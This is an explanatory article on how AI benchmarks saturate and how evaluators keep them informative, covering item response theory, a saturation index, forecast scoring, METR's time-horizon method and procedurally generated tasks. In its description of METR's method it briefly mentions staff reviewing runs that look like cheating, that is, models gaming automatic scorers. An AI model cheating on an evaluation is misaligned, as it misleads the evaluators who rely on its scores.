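# Designing AI evaluations that stay informative beyond the limits of current models

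## How a benchmark stops telling models apart

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed rule for marking them. An evaluator runs a model on every task, marks each attempt as a pass or a fail, and reports the share of passes as the model's score. Developers publish these scores in release announcements, buyers use them to compare products, and regulators and safety teams check them for signs that a model is getting close to a dangerous ability.

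Most of these uses need scores that differ when the models differ. If every model passes every task, or every model fails every task, the scores cannot show which model is better. Benchmarks tend to go from all models failing to all models passing, and lately many have done so within months. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions released at the end of 2023, lasted about two years. On the podcast of the research group Epoch AI, its head of benchmarking, Greg Burnham, calls that an impressive run.

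A benchmark is saturated when the top models score near its ceiling and their scores no longer distinguish them. At the opposite end of the scale is the floor, where all scores are equal because every model fails every task. The capability frontier, meaning the hardest tasks that the best current models can do, lies between the two. As models improve, the frontier moves to harder tasks, so even a good benchmark stops being informative if its tasks stay the same.

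### Why the information sits in the middle

The mathematics here is older than language models. Item response theory (IRT), which exam designers have used for decades, estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions on one common scale. In the simplest version, which Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, give as background to their study of AI benchmarks, a model of ability θ passes a task of difficulty b with probability

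p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

When ability equals difficulty, p is 50%. It rises to 73% when ability is one unit above difficulty and 88% when it is two units above, and then the curve flattens towards 100%. The curve flattens towards zero in the same way when ability falls below difficulty.

If one model has ability 0 and another has ability 1, their pass rates on a task of difficulty 0.5 are 38% and 62%, a 24-point gap that can be detected with a modest number of tasks. On a very easy task, of difficulty −5, the rates are 99.3% and 99.8%. On a very hard one, of difficulty 6, they are 0.2% and 0.7%. In both of these cases the gap is less than half a point, even though the difference in ability is the same.

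A second version of the formula gives each task a discrimination, a, which sets how steeply the pass rate climbs around the task's difficulty. The exponent becomes −a(θ − b). *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) uses this version and gives the information that one task provides about a model's ability as a² × p(1 − p). A small rise in ability raises the pass rate by a × p(1 − p) per unit of ability, which is the signal. A single pass-or-fail result has variance p(1 − p), which is the noise. Information is the signal squared divided by the noise, which simplifies to a² × p(1 − p).

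So for tasks of equal discrimination, usefulness depends only on p(1 − p). The table shows how quickly this value falls as p moves away from 0.5.

| Pass rate | p(1 − p) | Tasks needed to match 100 tasks at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 100 |
| 20% or 80% | 0.16 | 156 |
| 10% or 90% | 0.09 | 278 |
| 1% or 99% | 0.0099 | 2,525 |
| 0.1% or 99.9% | 0.001 | about 25,000 |

When all models score exactly 0% or 100%, no number of tasks can tell them apart. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, who fitted the formula to the answers of 192 models on eight safety benchmarks, discarded every question on which all the models had the same result. They point out that if such a question is left in, its estimated difficulty goes towards infinity, because any sufficiently extreme value fits the data equally well. When every model fails a task, the results show that it is too hard for all of them, but not by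 how much.

Many tasks in real benchmarks fall in the flat parts of the curve. Zhou and colleagues fitted a four-parameter variant of the formula to 12 models and 41,871 questions from 11 well-known benchmarks. The hardest questions rarely had a difficulty above 1.0, while top models such as DeepSeek-V3 had abilities well above 3.0. In the simple formula, a gap of two units means an 88% pass rate, even on the hardest questions. Those models are old now, and the gap on those benchmarks will have widened.

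*Laplace-PSN-IRT* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) reanalyzed the same 12 models on 29,309 of the questions and measured the share of questions that carried almost no information at a given level of ability. That share was 88% for the strongest model, 70% for the weakest, and 21% at the 25th percentile of ability. These figures treat each question's estimated difficulty as exact. Averaging over the uncertainty in the difficulties lowers the first two to 6.5% and 9.3%, so the pattern is believable but its size depends heavily on the method. The paper's finding that only 2 of the 66 pairs of models can be separated with 95% confidence is harder to accept. The 12 models range from a two-billion-parameter Gemma model to DeepSeek-V3, and with that many questions, ordinary sampling error would be too small to hide the difference between those two. The wide error bars probably come more from the paper's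 approximation than from real similarity between the models.

The same curve describes whole benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses it to put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale, with a slope for each benchmark that reflects how widely its tasks vary in difficulty. The paper illustrates the curve's two flat ends with older models. GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 is much more capable. At the other end, OpenAI's o1 and o3 would both probably ace WinoGrande, an early test of common sense. The flat ends are not always at 0% and 100%, because blind guessing scores 25% on four-option questions and wrong entries in the answer key can hold a perfect model below 100%.

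Linking benchmarks together avoids the problem for older models, because an easier test can separate models that score about the same on a harder one. At the top of the range, there is no harder test to link to. Ho and colleagues suspect that this led them to overestimate the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, since most of the scores on them come from models that do badly.

### An index of saturation

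*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel et al., 2026) examines how common saturation is and what causes it. The study covers 60 text-only benchmarks, drawn from 61 reports that large developers published between January 2022 and November 2025 and from widely cited papers. A team of 23 researchers recorded each benchmark's properties, such as its age, size, language and answer format, along with the scores of the five best models on its leaderboard.

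Their definition requires the top models' scores to be statistically indistinguishable and near the benchmark's ceiling. If the scores are indistinguishable but not near the ceiling, they call the benchmark stagnated. A stagnated benchmark may distinguish models again when a new kind of model arrives, as some mathematics tests did when reasoning models appeared. They use the best score any model has reached as the ceiling, on the grounds that nobody knows the true one.

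To turn this into a number they compare the spread among the five leaders with the statistical noise in the scores. With s₁ for the best score, s₅ for the fifth best and n for the number of test items, the steps are:

1. Replace n by an effective size, n_eff = √n.
2. Compute the standard error of the gap between the two scores, SE = √[ s₁(1 − s₁)/n_eff + s₅(1 − s₅)/n_eff ].
3. Divide the gap by it, R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE.
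4. Take the index as e^(−R²).

The index runs from 0 to 1 and is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the noise. Akhtar and colleagues count 0.7 and above as high saturation and 0.9 and above as very high.

Suppose the best model scores 0.95, the fifth scores 0.92, and the benchmark has 400 items. The effective size is 20, and the standard error is √(0.0475/20 + 0.0736/20), or about 0.078. The gap of 0.03 is 0.39 standard errors, so the index is e^(−0.149), or about 0.86, which counts as highly saturated.

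The square root in the first step strongly affects the index. Using all 400 items, as ordinary statistics would, gives a standard error of 0.017 and an index of 0.05, so the same leaderboard would count as barely saturated. Ignoring test size altogether gives an index of 0.99. Akhtar and colleagues chose the square root because their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and test size would have dominated the result if they had used the full n. They found that the choice hardly changes the ranking of benchmarks by saturation (rank correlations of 0.88 and 0.92 with the two alternatives), but only about a fifth of the benchmarks stay in the same one of their five categories. The index therefore works decently for comparing benchmarks but is a poor measure of how saturated any single benchmark is.

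Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation, 14 of them very high. MATH-500, a set of competition problems, had a saturation of 0.92, with the top five models scoring between 98.2% and 99.2%. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-written questions, had a saturation of 0.22, with the leading models 11.4 points apart.

### What went with saturation and what did not

Age was associated with saturation, though less clearly than one might expect. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, a difference that is not statistically significant. Age has a more consistent effect in a regression that includes all the recorded properties. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that years of optimising against a fixed target bring the leading models' scores closer together, but they note that their data cannot show the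 cause. Much of the effect may instead be due to older tests having been written for weaker models.

Test size was the other consistent predictor, with larger benchmarks less saturated. This correlation is partly arithmetic, because the formula for the index includes the number of items, so it should not count as a separate discovery about how benchmarks age. If the benchmark in the worked example had 10,000 items instead of 400 and the same two scores, its index would fall from 0.86 to 0.48. The advice to build bigger tests is still sound, because more items make small differences visible.

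Keeping the test set private made no measurable difference. Of all the results, this one conflicts most with common practice, but it rests on a comparison of four private benchmarks with 56 public ones, which could only have detected a very large effect. Secrecy does address contamination, the leaking of test questions into training data. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a standard test of software engineering as "increasingly contaminated" and recommends a replacement. But secrecy cannot stop models from getting better at the task, so a private test of fixed difficulty will still saturate.

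Several other supposed safeguards also failed to help. Benchmarks with free-form answers did no better than multiple-choice ones. English-only benchmarks looked more saturated than multilingual ones, which were on average 16 months younger. Citation counts were no longer significant after accounting for age. Expert-written benchmarks were less saturated than others of comparable age, which is the most encouraging finding for designers, but the comparison is shaky because benchmarks with different kinds of authors differ so much in age.

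LiveBench regularly replaces its questions to keep them out of training data, yet its index was 0.99, one of the highest in the study, with the leading models bunched at around 79%. Akhtar and colleagues still recommend refreshing benchmarks, which is a reasonable defence against leaks, but new questions of the same difficulty don't spread out the leading models' scores.

### The index at the floor

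LiveBench counts as stagnated under the study's definition because 79% is not obviously a ceiling, yet its index is higher than that of MATH-500. The index depends on the level of the scores only through s(1 − s) in the standard error, which is the same at 5% as at 95%. It therefore measures how tightly the leading models' scores cluster relative to the noise, and cannot show whether those scores are high or low.

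The extreme case is a benchmark that every model fails. The top five models all score zero, so the gap and the standard error are both zero. For cases with almost no uncertainty, Akhtar and colleagues add a tiny constant to the denominator, which makes R zero and the index exactly 1. If the best model then solves one task out of 400, the index drops only to 0.95. By this index, a benchmark on which every model scores zero is more saturated than MATH-500. Using the best observed score as the ceiling does not help, because the top model is then at the ceiling by definition, even with a score of zero.

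Akhtar and colleagues warn against reading a tight cluster of low scores as a solved task. The figure of 29 out of 60 counts benchmarks that no longer separate the leading models, whatever the reason, so it is wrong to quote it as the share of benchmarks that AI has solved. A benchmark with an index near 1 needs harder tasks if scores are near the ceiling and easier ones if they are at the floor.

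### Scoring forecasts as well as results

Besides scoring whether a model passes or fails, a tester can ask it how likely its own attempt is to succeed. There are two standard ways to grade these self-forecasts.

The Brier score is the mean squared gap between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, with a success counting as 1 and a failure as 0. Lower scores are better. Suppose a model attempts four tasks and gives itself chances of 90%, 60%, 30% and 20%. It passes the first and the third. The squared gaps are 0.01, 0.36, 0.49 and 0.04, and their mean is 0.225. The model did only slightly better than it would have by answering 50% every time, which scores 0.25.

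AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) depends only on the order of the forecasts. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure. In the example, the successes had forecasts of 90% and 30% and the failures 60% and 20%. The success had the higher forecast in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75, where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. Halving all the forecasts would leave the AUROC at 0.75 but worsen the Brier score to 0.28. AUROC measures how well a model's forecasts separate its successes from its failures, and the Brier score also penalises forecasts that are too confident or too cautious overall.

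When a model fails every task, AUROC is undefined because there are no successes to compare with the failures, but the Brier score can still be calculated. It can also distinguish between models that all have a pass rate of zero. If one such model predicted a 5% chance of success on every task and another predicted 70%, their Brier scores would be 0.0025 and 0.49.

A good Brier score is also easy to fake. A model that always predicts a 0% chance of success gets a perfect score on a test that it always fails. More generally, a forecaster who predicts the average pass rate p for every task has an expected Brier score of p(1 − p), the same quantity that measures the information in a task. At a 1% pass rate, that is 0.0099, which is close to perfect but requires no insight into any particular task. When pass rates are near 0% or 100%, a Brier score therefore means little unless it is compared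 with this baseline.

### Giving something up

If fixed tests of familiar kinds wear out this fast, designers have to change what they ask for. In Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), Burnham lists four properties that the classic reasoning benchmark combined:

- The tasks are text only.
- They have a short time horizon, which here means that a human expert needs hours and not weeks.
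- The answers are easy to grade.
- Human experts do better than the models.

GPQA, Burnham's main example of a benchmark that has now saturated, had all four. On this view, a new benchmark must give up at least one of them.

Dropping the text-only rule is the easiest option. Burnham's team laid out and labelled the parts of an IKEA kit, gave models the instruction manual, and asked which step first uses each part. The top models scored about 40% in spring 2026, on a task that takes a person well under half an hour. Tests could also use longer tasks, such as playing a series of card games and improving from one to the next, or writing a C compiler as good as the ones people use. For work that is hard to grade, Burnham suggests using judges from settings where people already assess each other. In 2025, for example, the official graders of the International Mathematical Olympiad marked AI solutions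 by the same criteria as human ones. Tests can also go beyond what human experts can do without becoming hard to grade, for instance by using unsolved mathematical problems for which a program can check a proposed solution.

Burnham admits that all four routes take more time and money than the old method. Giving up a property also doesn't guarantee that a benchmark will stay informative for long. On GraphWalks, which tests whether a model can keep track of a very long input, the best scores were below 40% until Claude Mythos scored 80%.

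### Starting near zero

Common advice is to make a benchmark so hard that current models get almost nothing right. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, recommend a starting score between 0.1% and 10% for the best models and consider a benchmark that starts at 80% already dead. They also cite a more extreme rule from Ofir Press, a co-creator of the coding benchmark SWE-bench, who suggests aiming for "-200%", meaning tasks so hard that models could improve threefold and still score zero.

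The reasoning is that a harder benchmark takes longer to saturate. But tasks in the recommended range differ greatly in how informative they are. A task with a 10% pass rate carries about 90 times as much information as one with a 0.1% pass rate, and a "-200%" task carries none until models have improved a great deal. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) presents an economic model of benchmarking in which a task discriminates best when its difficulty matches the frontier and less well as it gets easier or harder, so a test that all of today's models fail is as useless for comparing them as one they all pass.

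A benchmark that every model fails can start to distinguish between models as they improve, while a saturated one will not. But scores of zero don't show whether the first success is a week or years away. In ProgramBench, models must rebuild real programs such as SQLite from scratch, and every frontier model scored 0% when the benchmark came out in 2026. A week later, GPT-5.5 solved one task, as ProgramBench's creator, John Yang, discussed in an interview with the data company Snorkel AI (2026).

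A low starting score can also be an artefact of how the tasks were selected. In *What does your benchmark actually measure?*, the blogger shash42 objects to the popular practice of running a strong model on a pool of tasks and keeping only those it fails. If the model fails 30% of the pool, it scores 0% on the finished benchmark. But if those failures were pure bad luck, a second model of equal ability would be expected to score 70%. Failures are never pure luck, as shash42 acknowledges, but any luck in the selection makes scores on the finished benchmark rise faster than ability does.

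Burnham is less concerned about scores at either extreme. On Epoch AI's podcast, he says that it used to be too easy to make a benchmark that started at zero, and that even one that turns out to be saturated on release is worth having because it shows people that models can do the task. A score of 0% or 100% does show what models can or can't do, but it doesn't help rank them or measure how fast they are improving.

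Mixing difficulties can keep a benchmark informative for longer, but it makes the benchmark less informative at launch. If today's best model passes each task in a uniform test of 300 tasks half the time, and all the tasks have equal discrimination (a = 1), the information formula gives a total of 75. For a mixed test with 100 tasks at a 50% pass rate, 100 at 10% and 100 at 1%, the total is 35. Once models improve enough to pass the mixed test's middle group half the time, the uniform test's total falls to 27 and the mixed test's rises to 42. By the time they pass half of the hardest group, the totals are 3 and 34. The mixed test is also expensive to create because it needs 100 tasks that almost no model can yet do. Esposito and Zhang assume that this expense climbs ever more steeply as the frontier rises, because fewer and fewer people can write such tasks.

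## Difficulty measured in human time: METR's time horizon

A benchmark that mixes easy and hard tasks needs a way to order them by difficulty, preferably one that does not depend on which models have tried them. METR, a research non-profit, orders tasks by how long they take a skilled person. It introduced this approach in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which describes each model by its time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that the model completes with a given probability, usually 50%.

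A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long a model can work alone. AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where METR posts its measurements. METR treats a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could share them out. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix uncovers problems that only make sense to someone who knows what has already been tried.

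### From timed tasks to a horizon

METR computes a horizon in five steps:

1. It pays contractors, who have about five years of relevant experience on average, to do each task as quickly as they can.
2. It takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the task's length. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the length is two hours.
3. The model attempts each task six times, and a program marks each run as a pass or a fail. Staff review runs that look like cheating.
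4. METR fits a curve that relates the model's probability of success, p, to the task's length, t: ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t.
5. It reads off the length at which p is 50%, which is 2^(α/β), and the length at which p is 80%, which is 2^((α − 1.39)/β).

This is the item response formula from the previous section with the logarithm of human time in place of an estimated difficulty. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of success. A more capable model has a higher α, and β sets how much the odds fall each time the task doubles in length.

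Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the best model when METR published the method. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) gives the model's time horizons as 59 minutes at a 50% success rate and 15 minutes at 80%. Cutting the task to about a quarter of its length therefore raised the model's odds of success from even to 4 to 1, so each doubling in length roughly halved the odds.

| Task length | Odds of success | Predicted success rate |
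|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 1 hour | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 2 hours | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 4 hours | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| 8 hours | 1 to 8 | 11% |

The fitted curve has only two parameters, so its top and bottom cannot bend separately. In a January note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) warns that this keeps the 80% horizon from being fully independent of the 50% one, and calls the 80% horizon something of an afterthought. If a model improves on long tasks but stays the same on short ones, the curve becomes less steep and may cross 80% at a shorter task length, which would lower the 80% horizon even though the model has improved.

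The 50% success rate that defines a time horizon is also an average across tasks, and a model's success rate on any one task can be far from it. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's first suite of tasks. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So roughly two-thirds of its failures around that length came from tasks it never completed.

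In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, a statistical re-analysis, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found the same pattern across 26 models. If separate runs were independent, as the simple fit assumes, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs should have been all passes or all failures, but 83% were. Extra runs on the same task therefore add less information than their number implies, so making a suite more precise requires adding tasks.

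### Where the suite runs out

Unlike a percentage score, a model's time horizon can keep growing, because some tasks take people a month or a year. But METR estimates the horizon from a finite suite whose longest tasks take a person about 30 hours. When a model passes most of those, its 50% point is longer than any task in the suite, and METR has to extrapolate the curve to estimate it.

Suppose a model passes 70% of the 16-hour tasks, the longest in the data. If β is 0.7, as it was for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model's 50% time horizon is 37 hours. If β is 0.4, it is about 70 hours. Both fits give the same success rate on the 16-hour tasks, but their time horizons differ by a factor of nearly two.

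The original suite had 170 tasks: 97 from HCAST, a collection of software, cybersecurity and machine-learning tasks; 66 very short ones that METR wrote so that even weak models would pass some; and seven day-long research problems from RE-Bench. On these tasks, the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) enlarged the suite and more than doubled the number of long tasks.

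| | Original suite | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of 8 hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Of those, timed on humans | 6 | 5 |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Doubling time since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 50% horizon in minutes (95% interval) | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

As intended, the extra tasks lowered the upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5, from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. They also changed the estimates for earlier models. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and that of one early version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, which made growth since 2023 look faster. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and admits that it had no rigid rule for choosing them.

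METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, already describes the enlarged suite as nearly saturated. METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. When it added an early version of Claude Mythos in May, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Small decisions in the analysis also came to matter more. In a March note, METR (2026) reported that correcting a curve-fitting mistake had lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less.

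Saturation is therefore harder to see in a time-horizon suite than in an exam. Exam scores bunch up near 100%, but horizon estimates keep rising, and the only visible sign of saturation is the width of the error bars, which people tend to leave out when they repeat the number.

### Longer tasks and tasks of judgement

METR followed up in November 2026 with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a post whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new suite, TH2, adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original. The reported doubling time is 3.6 months, or about 110 days, which falls between the two recent figures for version 1.1. Those two figures differ only in their starting year, so the new number doesn't show either a slowdown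 or an acceleration.

Some of the new tasks test judgement in work that matters for automating AI research. In one, models score philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people. In another, models design new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers then grade. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of coverage in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff considered none of these evaluations useful. But the article also quotes METR as rating newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

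The two statements can both be true if a design can meet METR's bar without being useful to METR, or if the harsher verdict concerns a different batch of designs. The quoted ratings deserve more weight because they are METR's own words, and the verdict on usefulness is a journalist's paraphrase. The graded scale also showed a year of improvement that marking each design only as useful or not would have hidden, because every model would have scored zero.

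However, Matt Putz of METR expects that trends on tasks like these will remain difficult to establish. The usual kind of time horizon needs a measured human time and a scorer that returns a clear pass or fail, and these tasks have neither.

### A flat stretch in the scale

The time-horizon chart has a logarithmic axis, so an increase from 3 minutes to 30 takes up as much space as one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Readers naturally assume that the two increases represent equal progress. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption using METR's 228 tasks and 26 models.

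METR's formula assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian kept the rest of the formula but replaced the straight line with a flexible curve that can only go up, and estimated it from the results. The curve was close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where a task that takes a person ten times as long is hardly any harder for AI.

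When a model's success rate barely changes with task length, a small improvement can greatly increase its time horizon. If a model succeeds on 52% of 2-minute tasks and 48% of 30-minute tasks, its 50% horizon lies somewhere between those lengths. A gain of three percentage points at every length would push the horizon past 30 minutes, an increase of several doublings, though a user might never notice the difference.

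The new curve predicted results on held-out groups of tasks better than the straight line on all 12 measures that Nguyen and Fithian tried, although for most individual models the improvement was too small to be certain of. Most of the improvement was in GPT-4-era models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the two approaches give nearly the same results. The re-analysis is therefore a good reason to distrust the shape of the chart around 2023 and 2024, but it barely changes the horizon estimates for current models.

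This is more worrying for longer tasks. Difficulty may not keep rising in a straight line beyond 30 hours, and if it flattened again, modest improvements in models would produce very long time horizons. METR could only find out by running models on many tasks of that length.

Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these estimates matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than the pair's corrected horizons did. METR's chart may therefore represent general ability at software tasks well, with labels in minutes and hours that are only approximate.

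### Errors in the human times

Those labels depend on the people METR hired, and the times may be biased in both directions. METR believes they are probably too long, because its contractors lack the background that someone doing the same work in a job would have. It suggests reading a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours. Leaving failed attempts out of the average shortens the times, since the people who gave up would presumably have needed longer than those who finished.

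*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), calculates how much such errors affect the results. Taking failed attempts into account raised horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between contractors would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of ten hours could easily be four or twenty-three.

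The doubling time, by contrast, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Most of this stability follows from the algebra. If every human time is too short by the same factor c, correcting the times adds log₂ c to every task's position on the scale. This multiplies every model's horizon by c, so the ratio between any two horizons stays the same.

The argument fails if the error depends on the length of the task. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, the long tasks would look shorter than they are, and true growth would be faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler says this is the only bias that could change the doubling time, and has asked METR for the data to test it.

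Missing measurements pose a similar risk. Nguyen and Fithian find that 29% of the 228 tasks have no valid human time and rely on an expert's estimate instead. Among tasks of eight hours or more, 26 out of 31 rely on such estimates. The strongest models are therefore measured on tasks whose lengths are mostly estimated, and if experts tend to misjudge long tasks, the error will affect the newest points on the chart but not the older ones.

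Even a reliable doubling time for past progress doesn't determine how fast future progress will be. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four growth curves to the version 1.1 data. All four fit the past about equally well, but their forecasts differ greatly. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve by how well each one predicted later data. On three of its four measures, including METR's horizon, the best was a pair of straight lines, with reasoning models (those that write out a long chain of thought before answering) improving two to three times as fast as the others. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well. The claim that progress sped up after 2023 is well supported, but there are too few data to determine which kind of curve it follows.

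### Tidy tasks and untidy work

A program can score a task only if someone has defined success exactly, and real work seldom comes with such a definition. METR rates its tasks on sixteen factors that make work "messy". *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that the average task has 3.2 of these factors and that none has more than eight. METR's original paper found that models do much worse on the messier tasks, and its later work found that their performance drops substantially when people judge the results as a whole instead of relying on an automatic scorer.

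If messy tasks are harder for models than tidy tasks that take a person just as long, a suite of mostly tidy tasks will overstate models' horizons for ordinary work. The size of the overstatement is disputed. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons inferred from benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google have released about AI use inside the companies. For the best models of September 2026, the benchmark-based horizon at 80% success was 26.7 hours, which was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes).

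Messiness can't explain all of a gap that size. The 26.7-hour figure is extrapolated from general benchmark scores and is well past 16 hours, the point at which METR stops trusting its own measurements. An 80% threshold is also harsh for requests from real employees because some may be impossible as stated, an objection Naam discusses in an addendum. If 15% of requests are impossible, a model must succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall, and if more than 20% are impossible, it can't reach 80% at any task length. Still, the direction of the gap agrees with METR's own findings, and OpenAI has also reported that its models do worse on tasks set by its employees than on METR's original suite.

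The obvious remedy is to add loosely specified tasks, and TH2 begins to do this. But if these messier tasks are harder, the average horizon will depend on their share of the suite, and nobody knows what that share should be.

### Recording cost as well as time

Human time isn't enough by itself, because a task's messiness evidently helps predict whether a model will succeed even when the task's length is known. One proposal is to record several attributes of every task. Evaluators could record how long it takes people with and without AI, what it costs, what someone would pay for the result, and how much information a person had to give the model. They could then check which of these predict success and look for patterns in the tasks whose outcomes these attributes don't explain.

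An attribute is useful only if it tracks difficulty, though. SWE-Lancer, an OpenAI benchmark of freelance programming jobs, labels each job with the price a client paid for it. Price is easy to record and understand, but it had little correlation with how hard the jobs were for models.

The most promising candidate is the combined human and AI cost of completing a task. To measure it, an evaluator has a professional do the task with their usual AI tools, multiplies the hours worked by the professional's hourly wage, and adds the cost of running the models. If an engineer who earns $100 an hour spends five hours on a task and $60 on AI agents, the task costs $560.

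Measuring difficulty by the cost of human labor solves a practical problem that gets worse every year. Few programmers will now spend a week on a task without AI help, even for pay, and Epoch AI could not obtain any human times for MirrorCode, its benchmark of long programming tasks. Cost is also easier to measure on large projects. When five people hand work back and forth, it is unclear whose hours should count, but their wages can be added up. An expert's hour also costs more than a beginner's, which corrects for some of the differences in skill that affect METR's times.

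The weakness of measuring difficulty in dollars is that a task's cost falls as models improve. Suppose that a year later the same engineer needs one hour and $20 of AI use. The task now costs $120, almost four-fifths less, though the task is the same. A model's horizon in dollars could therefore stay level while its abilities grew. Keeping separate baskets of tasks, each priced at one date, would prevent this within a basket, but horizons from the 2026 and 2027 baskets would then be in different units. Cost looks like a good way to order tasks that are too long to time, but a poor replacement for human time on a chart that covers many years.

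### Joining benchmarks on one scale

Researchers can also estimate difficulty without human completion times by calibrating benchmarks against each other. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does this with the method of Ho and colleagues, which jointly estimates the abilities of models and the difficulties of whole benchmarks. METR's MCI model applies the same kind of item response theory.

A small example shows how two models can be compared without ever taking the same test. Give every benchmark a slope of 1 and set the difficulty of benchmark X to zero:

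1. Model A scores 50% on X, so its ability is 0.
2. Model B scores 88% on X, so its ability is 2.
3. Model B scores 50% on a harder benchmark, Y, so the difficulty of Y is 2.
4. Model C scores 88% on Y, so its ability is 4.

C is four units above A, although A never attempted Y and C never attempted X. With dozens of benchmarks there are many such chains, and the fitting procedure finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the scores. The result can cover years of progress, doesn't require timing humans, and isn't confined to software.

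The ECI lacks a meaningful unit. Its scale is fixed by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150, and a difference of 20 points doesn't translate into work that a model can do. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI's own staff. The two models in the title have the highest ECI scores of any model, but none of the six met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee. The index can rank those two models first, but Hong had to test them on real work to find out that they fell short of that standard.

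Joining benchmarks also adds no information that the individual benchmarks lack. If model C had scored 100% on Y, the four steps would show only that its ability is somewhere far above 2, and a still better model would get the same result. Although the scale has no upper limit, it can measure ability only up to the level tested by the hardest benchmark that some models partly pass.

The links between benchmarks can also fail. Y's difficulty relative to X is known only from model B, which scored in the middle on one and fairly high on the other. If B had scored 100% on X and 0% on Y, it would not link them, and the distance between them could be anything. The faster models improve, the more likely this is, because scores on a benchmark may go from near 0% to near 100% within one or two releases. Epoch AI says the main limit on its study of acceleration is the shortage of benchmarks that span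 a wide range of models. An index like the ECI therefore needs a steady supply of harder tests, each ready while the best models still pass only part of the previous one.

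## Generated tasks whose difficulty can be raised

In procedural generation, a program builds each task from a recipe and checks the answer. The program has a setting that controls difficulty, which the evaluator raises when models pass the current level. Every test can use new tasks, so leaked questions matter less.

Adaptive tests also adjust difficulty, by picking each task to suit the model taking the test. In a contest, the difficulty comes from the opponent. Each of these methods has a limited scale, for a different reason.

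### Making a puzzle bigger

The Tower of Hanoi is the standard example. Discs of different sizes are stacked on one of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom, and the player has to move the whole stack to another peg. Only the top disc of a stack can move, and a larger disc can never go on a smaller one. To move n discs, the player moves the n − 1 smaller ones to the spare peg, then the largest disc to the target peg, and then the smaller ones on top of it. The minimum number of moves is therefore M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1, with M(1) = 1, or 2^n − 1. Three discs take 7 moves, 10 take 1,023, and 20 take just over a million.

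Adding discs to the Tower of Hanoi makes the solution longer, but the procedure stays the same. Suppose a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time and its errors are independent. It will solve 7 discs in 88% of attempts, 10 discs in 36% and 12 discs in 2%. Halving the error rate per move lets a model make twice as many moves at the same success rate, which is enough to handle one more disc. If errors do follow this pattern, the number of discs a model can handle measures how reliably it carries out a known procedure.

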